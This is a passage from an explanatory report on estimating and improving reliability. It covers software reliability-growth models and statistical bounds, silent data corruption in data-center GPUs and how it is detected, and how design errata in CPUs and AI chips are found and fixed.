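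The forecasts also depended heavily on how exposure was measured. Wood got his best results with execution time, the hours for which the tests actually ran. When he used calendar weeks for Release 4, the calculation gave no estimate until week 15. It then gave a total of 457 faults, which fell to 85 by week 19. Over the same weeks, the forecasts based on execution time moved only from 48 to 52, and the eventual total was 51. Calendar time keeps accumulating when a schedule conflict or a serious fault stops the tests, so a week may pass without failures only because no tests ran. Counting test cases didn't work either, because Tandem ran many short, simple tests early on, and these found fewer faults than the long ones.

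Even with execution time, Wood found that the forecasts became stable only after about 60% of the test period. In week 8 of Release 3's twelve-week test, the model predicted that 109 faults remained, and by week 12 it predicted 23. His 90% confidence intervals were often more than twice as wide as the number of remaining faults he was trying to predict, so the close match between forecasts and results was partly luck.

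### Why the National Research Council distrusts long forecasts

The National Research Council's panel considers growth models reasonable for planning how much testing to pay for in defense programs, since so little is known at that stage that no method is clearly better. It also accepts them for tracking progress if someone checks the assumptions, although it doubts that they do this better than ordinary curve fitting. It does not support using them for forecasting without a comprehensive validation, which it expects would regularly show that the models can't predict reliability beyond the very near future.

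A National Research Council panel prefers models that use measurements of the code itself, such as how many lines programmers have recently added, changed or deleted, to models that fit a curve to past failures. Researchers have found that heavily changed code tends to have more faults. Hours of testing, by contrast, are often a poor guide to reliability, because so much depends on what happens in those hours. The panel also notes that developers often work until their program passes every automated test, which leaves no failures to fit a curve to. In addition, models such as Goel–Okumoto allow reliability only to rise, although a bad repair can lower it.

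Wood's results contradict the panel less than they first appear to. He forecast only one year ahead, for products his company knew well, and changed his methods when the data looked odd. His sample was also small, with four releases from one company. The forecast that an MTBF will reach 1,000 hours after 6,700 hours of testing is much more ambitious, because it extends a trend to almost seven times the length of the test that produced it.

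### When the test differs from real use

Every forecast from test data depends on the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* states that, for systems that respond to separate demands, such as emergency shutdown systems, the number of tests of each kind of demand should be proportional to how often that kind occurs in use.

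Suppose that a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a failure, 2,970 of them in English and 30 in Hindi. If real users write in the same proportions, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers will fail. But if half of the users write in Hindi, the 30 Hindi tests matter far more than the English ones. Thirty passes are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10% in Hindi, and so nearly 5% overall, which is about fifty times the 1-in-1,000 limit.

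Engineers sometimes leave a margin for such differences. In a US defense planning example that the National Research Council reproduces, the developers aim for a mean time between failures of 90 hours by the end of development testing. They assume that it will drop by 10%, to 81 hours, when the system moves to more realistic tests, and they need only 65. This works if the drop is about as large as they expect, but nobody can calculate a suitable margin for a kind of use that the testers didn't think of.

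Learning-curve models therefore suit some flaws in AI systems better than others. The software that passes requests to an AI model often handles a large and fairly steady flow of work, and a repair can reach every copy, so its failures could plausibly follow a learning curve. Manufacturing defects fit less well because replacing one bad chip doesn't fix the others, though engineers can still use the models to track improvements in a chip's design or in the factory that makes it. Weaknesses that attackers exploit probably fit worst. Attackers switch to another method when a developer blocks one, and they share methods that work, so the number of failures depends on their skill and effort as well as on how many weaknesses remain.

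### What a test without failures shows

If a test produces no failures, Crow's formulas are useless, but a simpler calculation still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails at a constant rate r, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt), which drops to 5% when rt is about 3. A rate above 3/t would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/t is the 95% upper confidence bound. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the bound is 3 failures per 1,000 hours, so the test shows only that the MTBF is at least 333 hours, with 95% confidence. The true MTBF may be far longer.

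Halving the bound requires twice as much testing, so very low rates are impractical to demonstrate. The table gives the testing needed for 95% confidence.

| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Below 1 per million hours | 3 million | 342 years |
| Below 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

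Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but 10,000 machines would still need 34 years to support the claim in the last row. They would also all have to run the same version throughout, as the UK nuclear industry's rule on altered programs implies. One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/t to about 4.7/t, so the developer would need over 50% more testing to support the same claim.

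Even when faults are repaired as they are found, reaching a high mean time between failures (MTBF) can take far more testing time than the MTBF itself. Littlewood and Strigini examined the ratio of testing time to the MTBF achieved, which they called the "heroic debug" factor. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* says there is evidence from real systems that this ratio can keep rising as testing continues. In the worked example, the ratio rises from 3 after 1,000 hours of testing, when the MTBF is 336 hours, to 6.7 when the MTBF reaches 1,000 hours. On the same trend, an MTBF of one million hours would take about 1.1 billion hours of testing, more than a thousand times the MTBF.

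### A worst case for a known number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield found a way to set a limit on future failures without extending a trend. Their method needs an estimate of how many faults a program has at release, but it doesn't need to know how often each one causes a failure. If a program has N faults and engineers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure, the expected failure intensity after t hours of use can be no higher than

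N/(et)

where e is about 2.718.

If a fault causes failures at rate r and is repaired once it causes one, the probability that it remains after t hours is e^(−rt). Its expected contribution to the failure intensity at that point is r multiplied by this probability, or re^(−rt). This contribution is small both for faults with a high rate, which have almost certainly been repaired by then, and for faults with a low rate, which rarely cause failures. The table shows the effect after 1,000 hours.

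| Fault causes a failure once every | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 9.9 |

A fault's contribution is greatest when r equals 1/t, where it is 1/(et), so N faults together can contribute at most N/(et). After 1,000 hours, a program with 100 faults has a worst-case MTBF of about 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, the worst case is about 272 hours.

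This worst case would occur only if every fault had a failure rate of 1/t. When rates are spread widely, most faults contribute very little at any given time. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if failure rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about four. They expect it to be within a factor of ten for most real programs. They later obtained a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested.

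The bound also means that the ratio of testing time to MTBF cannot exceed N/e, where N is the number of faults. For 100 faults the limit is about 37, while Crow's model has no limit because it assumes an unlimited number of faults. With 100 faults, reaching an MTBF of one million hours would take at most 37 million hours of use and repair, or about 4,200 years on a single machine, instead of 1.1 billion hours.

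The proof assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, that engineers diagnose each fault at its first failure, and that every repair works. Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when these assumptions fail. If engineers identify a fault only after it has caused five failures, the bound becomes five times as high. If a repair introduces a new fault, the exposure time for that fault starts at zero, but the most it can add to the failure intensity shrinks as time passes. A change in the mix of inputs can push the failure intensity above the bound until the program has run long enough under the new conditions.

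They compared the predicted minimum mean time between failures (MTBF) with several sets of failure records. In an experiment with three versions of a program, which had 31 distinct faults in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum. The one that fell far short came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. In records from a type of telephone switch, the MTBF was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it dropped when the company installed switches at new sites, where customers used them differently. In two older sets of software data, the MTBF sometimes fell below the minimum, and its wide swings suggest that the conditions of use kept changing.

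These comparisons are encouraging but make the task look easier than it is. Bishop and Bloomfield set N to the number of faults testing had revealed in the experiment, and for the other records they assumed it was about one and a half times the number already known. But a developer has to estimate N before release, perhaps from the length of the program and the number of faults in similar ones. If that estimate is ten times too low, the bound will be too.

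A trained model may have no sensible value of N. A programmer can usually say where one software fault ends and another begins, but a model's tendency to give harmful answers to a certain kind of question could count as one weakness or as thousands. Retraining may also reduce the tendency without removing it, which would violate one of the proof's main assumptions.

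## How long does it take to find a faulty AI chip in a data center?

A faulty chip can run in a data center for months before anyone notices, because many defects cause no crashes and leave nothing in the logs. At ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, burn-in testing caught only a quarter of the GPUs that made silent errors, and 40% were found about a year after deployment. Once engineers suspect a bad chip in a training run, finding it used to take days but can now take less than an hour, at least when the fault causes errors often.

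### Wrong answers without an alarm

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. For example, if a chip multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the program continues with the wrong product. The chip may get the same multiplication right a moment later.

Data centers protect memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). When the hardware stores a number, it also stores a few check bits calculated from that number. When it reads the number back, it recalculates the bits, and a mismatch shows that something changed in storage. ECC can't catch a number that was already wrong when it was stored. If a faulty circuit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with check bits that match 5, so every later check passes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ByteDance's faulty GPUs with healthy ones and found nothing unusual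 in their ECC error counts, clock speeds, temperature limits or status registers.

ECC can also miss the memory errors it is meant to catch. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another ByteDance GPU whose memory changed one bit of a stored number without triggering ECC.

Particles from space can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but these errors are rare and don't recur on the same device. Meta estimates that silent data corruption (SDC) now affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for radiation. Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed was reproducible on the same GPU. Stopping SDC therefore mostly means finding and removing the faulty chips.

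### What a faulty chip does to a model

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators combine their results at every step, so one chip's error reaches all of them. Meta describes two common outcomes. The error can produce a value that isn't a valid number, which spreads through later calculations until the whole run halts. It can also produce a wrong but plausible value that distorts the gradients, which are used to adjust the model's parameters. Training then appears to continue normally, and the damage can take weeks or months to show.

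In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, doing the arithmetic in exactly the same order so that any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. When they trained models from scratch, the two models' parameters drifted steadily apart. But the training loss (a measure of prediction error) was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, so engineers who watched only the loss would not have noticed the problem.

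Drift doesn't always make a model less accurate. The researchers adapted an existing model to six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as those from healthy ones. The faults usually changed the models' answers no more than shuffling the training data differently did. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored 0% on a reading test, compared with 91% for the model from a healthy machine. The same faulty machine produced normal models for other tasks. These were short runs on single machines, so they can't show how often a faulty chip ruins a large model.

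A faulty chip that runs a finished model gives wrong results to users. Meta says that one such chip can affect thousands of people and that the errors can bypass privacy and integrity policies. For example, a safety filter running on a faulty chip might miscalculate a score and let a harmful answer through.

### Tests before deployment

Factories test each chip only briefly. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes. They stress chips with heat and voltage, a process called burn-in, but many weak chips survive it. The company that assembles the servers may then test them for a couple of days, and the data center's owner can test them again before using them.

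Mitra and colleagues, who worked on Google's fleet, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million are defective despite passing factory tests, compared with the 500 or fewer that the industry expects. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption (SDC), which matches Meta's figure of one in a thousand. The SDC rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. The newest-generation platform had a rate of 625, but this could still rise because the platform had been in service for less time than the others. All of these estimates are minimums because tests miss some defective chips.

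For one widely used server platform, Google recorded how it found the machines with defective chips.

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| A few days of tests before deployment | 12% |
| Tests during idle time, maintenance or repair | 29% |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software | 10% |

Almost nine-tenths of the defective machines were therefore already in service when Google found them. One reason is that faulty chips can run for a long time between errors. Among CPUs (general-purpose processors) known to cause silent data corruption, the median chip gave one wrong output per 1,220 hours of checking. For faulty accelerators running training jobs, the rate was one per 1,090 hours, or about 45 days. If errors come at random at the CPU rate, a three-day test has a 6% chance of exposing the median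 faulty chip. Raising that chance to 95% would take about five months of continuous testing. Google caught more than 6% of the defective machines before deployment, presumably because some chips fail much more often than the median and others crash.

Factories learn slowly from the chips they missed. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the vendors, choosing those that seem most worth investigating, and each diagnosis takes many engineers several months. In 36% of these cases, the vendor couldn't reproduce the problem. Another 29% of the chips failed tests that they had passed before shipping, which suggests that they had deteriorated since. The vendors developed a new test that would catch similar defects in only 18% of cases. (Of the rest, 10% had defects that the vendor knew its tests missed but could not yet test for, and 7% suffered damage on the way.)

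### When ByteDance's faulty GPUs came to light

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption (SDC) in detail. Ten had failed tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted live training. They also traced when each confirmed case in ByteDance's production clusters was first discovered.

| When the SDC came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
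| Burn-in, before deployment | 25% |
| First two months of use | 25% |
| Later in the first six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Half of the faulty GPUs were found within two months, but most of the others took about a year. The sample was at most a few dozen GPUs, so each row represents only a handful. The sample is also censored, so although no delay in it was much longer than a year, older fleets may have longer ones.

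Nobody knows when each GPU made its first error, so these delays don't measure how long detection took. Zheng and colleagues think most of the late cases were healthy chips that wore out. They report that error rates usually rise once a GPU begins to fail, and the vendor's analysis pointed to electrical resistance that changes under heavy use. But a chip that was defective from the start and made very rare errors could also take a year to be noticed. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and don't consider ordinary aging the likely cause.

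Better factory tests could catch defects that are present from the start, but only repeated checks can catch those that develop later. ByteDance's timeline may not apply to the newest accelerators. Zheng and colleagues don't name the GPU model, and they say the timing depends on the chip's generation, cooling, workload and maintenance.

### Periodic tests and tests during live work

Meta has compared two ways of testing CPUs that are already in service. The first runs a few minutes of tests when a machine leaves service for a software upgrade or a repair, which happened to each machine about once every 180 days. The second runs tests lasting a fraction of a second alongside the machine's normal work, many times a month.

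Either the short tests or the maintenance tests could catch 70% of the faulty CPUs found. The short tests found these within 15 days, while the maintenance tests took about six months. Another 7% turned up only in the short tests, and 23% only in the maintenance tests. The short tests used about one-fortieth as much testing time in total, but an operator who relied on them alone would have missed that 23%.

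The interval between tests sets a minimum for the average wait. If a chip goes bad at a random moment and the operator tests it every T days, the next test is T/2 days away on average. If each test has a probability p of exposing the fault, the average wait is

T × (1/p − 1/2).

If a chip is tested every 180 days and the test always detects the fault, the average wait to find it is 90 days. If each test has only a 30% chance of detecting the fault, the average wait is 510 days. Meta has since shortened its maintenance-test cycle to between 45 and 60 days, and at 60 days the same 30% chance gives an average wait of 170 days. These averages assume that each test has an independent chance of finding the fault, but repeating a test won't find a fault that appears only in calculations the test doesn't include.

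Meta's third method needs no tests. It searches software crash records for signs that one processor core is at fault, and Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%. The method may not work well on AI chips. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to ByteDance's GPUs, it found only 17.5% of the faulty ones, the worst result of any method they tried.

### Checking the arithmetic during training

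Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that checks a model's training calculations as they happen. It first uses checks that take little compute to look for signs of an error, then confirms the error before raising an alarm.

One check uses a shortcut for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of the work in training. If a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B, the sum of each row of the product must equal the result of multiplying A by the row sums of B. In symbols, with **1** standing for a column of ones,

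(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the column (11, 15) also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip calculates 23 instead of 22, the first row of the product adds up to 42 instead of 41, and the mismatch reveals the error. The second calculation takes little computation because it multiplies A by a single column instead of a whole matrix.

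Rounding makes this harder in practice because AI training uses low-precision numbers, and small rounding differences between the two routes can hide a real error. When Ma and colleagues tried an older version of the check on their 15 faulty machines, it flagged errors frequently on only one. AEGIS takes its sums from the more precise running totals that the chip keeps before it rounds the final answer. In tests with artificial errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for the version that used rounded answers to detect them as reliably.

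The other check takes even less computation. To save memory, training software often deletes intermediate results and recalculates them later. A healthy GPU should get exactly the same results both times, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each, and any difference confirms an error. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS detected. When the matrix check finds a mismatch, AEGIS saves the relevant numbers and repeats the calculation while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. If AEGIS confirms an error, engineers can remove the GPU and restart training from the last saved copy of the model.

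In 35 million GPU-hours of real training, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%, which is equivalent to losing 86 GPUs in a run on 10,000. Lei and colleagues kept the slowdown this small by running the matrix check on only a sample of calculations. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so without AEGIS the other 15 could have gone unnoticed. Other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, in a part of the model it didn't cover, and it may have missed others.

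### How often a large training run meets a bad chip

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Running that many hours would take a single GPU more than 200 years and 10,000 GPUs about eight days. AEGIS found 13 of the incidents in the first half of the deployment and 5 in the second. If the two halves had equal GPU-hours, 10,000 GPUs would have had an incident about every 6 days in the first half and every 15 days in the second.

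Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to the removal of faulty GPUs. This is plausible, since removing faulty units also lowers the failure rate in the first phase of the bathtub curve. The fall could also be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, at least 13 of the 18 incidents would still have happened in the first half about 5% of the time, and more often if some GPUs caused several incidents each.

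Meta and Google have reported similar rates of silent data corruption (SDC) in their own training runs. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six interruptions to SDC during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. Google estimated that an SDC event occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini.

The two companies' figures agree less closely than they seem to, because the companies ran different numbers of chips and counted different things. Meta's six interruptions came in about 21 million GPU-hours, which would mean one every 14 days on 10,000 GPUs. Meta counted only interruptions, and if ByteDance had counted only its three visible failures, its rate would have been one every 49 days. The difference could be chance because there were so few events, but both figures probably leave out many silent errors.

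Silent data corruption (SDC) accounts for a small share of hardware failures. Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that its 16,000-GPU run had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, with GPU SDC responsible for roughly 1.4% of them. That is about one failure per 44,000 GPU-hours, or five years of running a single GPU. Most of these failures are much easier to deal with than SDC because a machine that stops working is easy to notice.

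### Replaying the failure

When training goes wrong, engineers usually suspect the software first. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that ByteDance started from the same saved model. The loss jumped in six of them, but not always at the same point. A software bug would normally cause a jump at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect a chip. In other cases, teams spent days or weeks looking for software bugs that didn't exist.

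Engineers can check for a faulty GPU by repeating its work on other GPUs and comparing the results, but results can differ even between healthy GPUs. This is because GPUs add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. ByteDance fixes the order throughout training so that healthy GPUs give bit-for-bit identical results. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

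ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, works in two stages. First, it divides the GPUs into two halves, gives both the same data and replays fewer than 100 training steps from a saved copy of the model. It compares fingerprints of the results to find the group of machines whose results don't match the others. Engineers remove that group, and training resumes within an hour. In the second stage, while the main run continues, SDCHunter compares every intermediate result from the suspect group with those from a healthy group. The first mismatch identifies the faulty GPU, usually in less than another hour. The same work used to take several days. By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, the system had identified 40 faulty GPUs.

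In a test with artificial errors, SDCHunter found 91% of them, after an average of three training steps. Watching the training loss found only 16%, after an average of 127 steps.

Some faults show up far too rarely for such a quick search to find them. Across ByteDance's faulty GPUs, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% to 10⁻⁶%, or one in 100 million. If each replay has a small probability p of showing the error, engineers need about 3/p replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. The arithmetic is the same as for the 3/t bound for tests without failures. The table assumes, for illustration, that each replay takes one second.

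| Replays that show the error | Replays needed for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 second |
| 1% | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶% | 300 million | 9.5 years |

Testing more GPUs wouldn't shorten the wait, because only the suspect GPU has the defect. The "under an hour" figure therefore can't hold for the rarest faults unless the engineers are very lucky, and Zheng and colleagues themselves say that intermittent errors may take hours to reproduce. A fault this rare would do less harm in any given week, although a single error can spoil a model.

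### Do standard tests catch most faulty GPUs?

Standard tests run set calculations while the GPU is out of service, and ByteDance's two studies seem to disagree about how many faulty GPUs these tests catch. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier ByteDance paper in which the vendor's diagnostic tests caught about 70%. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests miss more than 60%. In their comparison, the vendor's tools caught 30% of the GPUs with confirmed silent data corruption (SDC), a popular stress test caught 20%, and a method that searches for inputs that expose the fault caught 37.5%.

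The difference probably comes from which GPUs each study counted. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's tests on eight machines known to have silent data corruption (SDC), and the tests caught only two, but they note that all eight had already passed strict testing before joining the training cluster. If tests catch 70 of 100 defective GPUs before they join a cluster, running the same tests later on the other 30 will catch few of them. Many of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues counted had also passed earlier tests.

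The 70% figure is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to test new GPUs, because the tests remove many bad chips with little effort. When a training run has just gone wrong, the lower figures matter more, because the chips in that run have already passed such tests and passing them again is weak evidence that they work properly.

SDCHunter scored 100% in the comparison, but this is weak evidence that it finds every faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues measured it against GPUs they had already confirmed as faulty, in many cases with SDCHunter, so a GPU that every method missed would not be counted. The 91% from the tests with artificial errors is a fairer estimate, provided that real faults behave like the artificial ones.

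### Why a passed test proves so little

*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of CPUs by Google and Stanford researchers, looks more closely at why tests miss faulty chips. It starts from the idea that a defective chip can give different answers to the same calculation, depending on what it was doing just before. The researchers' tool takes an ordinary program, makes the chip perform each instruction twice and compares the answers. It needs no list of correct results, so almost any program can serve as a test.

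They ran these tests on more than 3,000 servers that Google had set aside as suspicious, and found defects in 100. In the programs based on Google's own published tests, the new checks found 89 defective servers, 39% more than the 64 found by the programs' original checks. Six servers failed only the original checks, and another six that Google or the vendor had already confirmed as defective passed every check.

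The researchers tried to reproduce the errors with shorter tests on 14 defective servers. They ran the instruction that had failed by itself, repeatedly, for 100 hours on each core, and only one server failed again. Running the short block of code around the instruction made one more server fail. On the other 12, the error appeared only in longer programs, and the short tests didn't reproduce it even when they used the same numbers that had triggered it before. Testing time is therefore a poor measure of how well a chip has been checked for these faults if the test doesn't resemble real work.

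These results are for CPUs, but GPUs can be just as erratic. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. The vendor's diagnostic tool detected a memory fault in another of their GPUs, but after a restart that GPU passed every offline test. A month later the silent errors came back, and the tool reported the same fault.

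## How long do design and security flaws in AI chips take to find and fix?

A design error is present in every chip made to that design, so replacing the chip doesn't fix it. Chipmakers look for these errors before manufacturing, but they miss some, which are found over several years of use. New software can sometimes work around an error within weeks. Changing the silicon takes longer and helps only the people who buy later chips.

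### Testing a chip before it exists

Engineers write a chip's design as code, which they can test in three ways. Simulation runs the design on ordinary computers one clock cycle at a time, and engineers compare the results with the specification. They can see every internal signal, but simulation is very slow. Emulation uses special hardware to imitate the circuit, and is fast enough to start an operating system on it. Formal verification proves mathematically that the design always has a certain property, such as that two parts of the chip never write to the same place in memory at once. The proof covers only the properties that engineers thought to state, and a whole chip has too many possible states to prove everything about it.

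Errors that occur only when several conditions coincide are especially hard to find. If an error requires three unrelated conditions, and each holds in one clock cycle out of 1,000, the error will appear about once in a billion cycles. With a fourth such condition, it will appear about once in a trillion. The table gives the average wait at round-number speeds, chosen for illustration.

| Method | Cycles per second | Wait with three conditions | Wait with four conditions |
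|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| Emulation | 1 million | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| Finished chip | 1 billion | 1 second | 17 minutes |

Engineers can run many simulations side by side and steer them toward suspicious combinations, so they do better than the table suggests. Even so, at these speeds 10,000 simulators running for a year would run fewer cycles than a million finished chips do in one second. Customers will therefore encounter combinations that no tester tried. In *RemembERR*, a database of published errors in Intel and AMD processors, 49% of the errors need a combination of at least two different types of trigger.

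Engineers judge how thoroughly they have tested a chip partly by coverage, the percentage of listed situations that their tests have exercised. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processor designs, warns that even coverage near 100% doesn't guarantee a correct chip. The tests may have exercised two situations separately but never together, or the list may omit the situation that triggers a flaw. One of the paper's examples is an Intel processor that can save a data pointer incorrectly under rare conditions.

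Security errors can be even harder to spot. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) found that many escaped both manual inspection and industry-standard tools. The difficult ones involved several parts of the chip, the timing of operations, subtle states of the cache (the chip's fast local memory) or the interaction between hardware and firmware (the low-level software that controls it). Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes a similar problem with errors in general. A finished chip can fail even when each part passes its own tests, because different teams checked the parts separately and nobody wrote down what each team assumed about the others.

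### How many chips work the first time?

Before ordering a production run, a chipmaker has a factory make a first version to test. If that version isn't good enough, engineers correct the design and the factory makes another. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and testing chips, surveys engineers about this with Wilson Research Group. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents working on chips reported success with the first version, down from 14.4% in 2024.

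The rate of first silicon success also fell in earlier surveys, from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 (Flaherty, *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*). Some of the drop between 2022 and 2024 may come from surveying different people, because Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that Siemens used to find participants through industry lists, including the members of its own training site, and now uses an outside company that screens people for relevant experience.

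The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare because both used the same recruitment method. The 2026 study had 320 participants on chip projects, according to its executive findings. If all of them answered the question, the random error on the 5% is about 2.4 percentage points, too little to explain a fall of more than nine points. The mix of projects might explain some of the fall. Engineers working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators were especially well represented in 2026, and these chips are probably harder to get right than simpler ones. Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, writes that the study doesn't establish any single cause.

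Most of these errors delay a chip but never reach its users, so the 5% figure is weak evidence of how many remain in the version sold. The survey's other group, who work with FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), reported a rise in errors that reached production.

### Repairs, from the quickest to the most complete

Once a chip is in use, its maker has four main options. They run roughly from the quickest to the slowest.

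| Repair | Does it help chips already sold? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New driver, firmware or microcode | Yes, once the owner installs it | It can't reach every error and may slow the chip |
| Switching off a feature | Yes | The owner loses the feature and perhaps some speed |
| New masks and another production run | No | It delays or interrupts production |
| A correction in the next generation | No | Customers must wait and then buy new chips |

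Processors carry out some of their instructions by running small internal programs called microcode. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) explains how a manufacturer can correct these programs after selling the chip. Each time the computer starts, its firmware or operating system loads a patch into a small memory on the processor, which is erased when the power goes off. If the processor reaches an instruction that the patch covers, a trigger diverts it to the corrected version. The paper suggests that the Pentium division bug of 1994 helped persuade manufacturers to develop such updates. Space for patches is limited, and *When a Patch is Not Enough* reports that microcode can't correct many hardware bugs.

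An error in some AMD processors illustrates the second option. A core may hang after about 1,044 days. NetBSD's *History log of /src/sys/arch/x86/x86/errata.c*, a record of changes to an operating system, says the remedy is to disable a power-saving state called CC6. This slows some of the processors, because their fastest cores can reach full speed only while half of the cores are in that state. In October 2023 NetBSD's developers added code that waits 1,000 days before disabling CC6, which postpones the slowdown until the hang is near. An ordinary test would have had to run for nearly three years to find this error before launch.

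Changing a chip's circuits requires new masks, the patterned plates the factory uses to print each layer. *Intel Releases Pentium Errata List* (1995) explains that designers could often correct an error by changing only one or two metal layers. These layers connect the chip's components, so changing them rewires the chip without a complete redesign. Each new version is called a stepping, and Intel named the first one A0.

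Some errors outlast even the next redesign. *RemembERR* traced certain bugs through 11 generations of processors.

### When published errors appear, and how many Intel fixes

*RemembERR* gathered every erratum that Intel published for its Core processors, and AMD for its processors, between 2008 and 2022. Many of the 2,563 entries described the same error in different documents, and removing the duplicates left 1,128. (*ISAAC* counts over 2,600 errata for the two companies, probably including many of the same duplicates.) More than two-thirds of the errors occur in virtual machines, which cloud companies use to divide one server among several customers, or require a special mode for managing the system. The manufacturers suggested no workaround for 35.9% of Intel's errors and 28.1% of AMD's.

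Intel's lists show how slowly such errors emerge. Intel (2025) dates every addition to the list for its 12th-generation Core processors, which first appeared in October 2021.

| Period | Errata added |
|---|---|
| First list, October 2021 | 24 |
| November 2021 to October 2022 | 23 |
| November 2022 to October 2023 | 18 |
| November 2023 to October 2024 | 13 |
| November 2024 to August 2025 | 4 |

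Intel added over 70% of the 82 errata after it first published the list, and was still adding them almost four years later. The number added each year falls much as a learning curve would predict. But calendar time is a poor measure of exposure, as Wood found at Tandem. The number of these processors in use has changed over the four years, and engineers may now be paying less attention to an old product. The dates also show when Intel published the errata, and it may have known about some of them for months beforehand.

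Most of the errors stay in the chips. Intel later removed three of the first 69 errata from the list. It marks 51 of the other 66 as having no planned fix and 15 as fixed. "Fixed" can mean a fix in hardware, firmware or software, so Intel repaired at most 23% of these errors in silicon, and perhaps far fewer.

Many of the unrepaired errors are minor. Several make a performance counter inaccurate, which seldom matters except to someone tuning a program. The errors that Intel fixed include system hangs and one that could stop a processor from loading the most recent data. Intel fixed only one of the 21 errors that remain from the original list, compared with 14 of the next 45. Most likely, it had already dealt with the serious errors it knew of before launch and had decided that the others were acceptable.

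Some design errors give no sign that anything is wrong. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* describes one in AMD's Zen 5 processors, though Intel is a competitor with an interest in AMD's mistakes. An instruction that supplies random numbers for encryption could fail while reporting success. A program could not detect the failure and might use a predictable number to make a secret key. The errors in ByteDance's GPUs were also silent, but they came from defects in individual chips rather than from the design.

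All of these figures are for CPUs. AMD's errata list for its EPYC 9005 server processors had reached revision 1.30 by July 2025, six months after the list's first public release (AMD, 2025). There appears to be no comparable public database for AI accelerators, so outsiders can't count how many design errors a GPU or TPU has or how many its maker fixes. Graphics hardware does have such errors. Intel's list includes one that can hang the GPU when a program uses a feature called async compute, and Intel has no plans to fix it.

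### Nvidia's Blackwell flaw

One design error in an AI accelerator, Nvidia's new Blackwell GPU, became public because it threatened to delay a product that many companies were waiting for. Nvidia had already sent samples to customers when news reports said, at the beginning of August 2024, that the error could delay the chips by months. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC, which manufactures the chips, had found the flaw late in the process.

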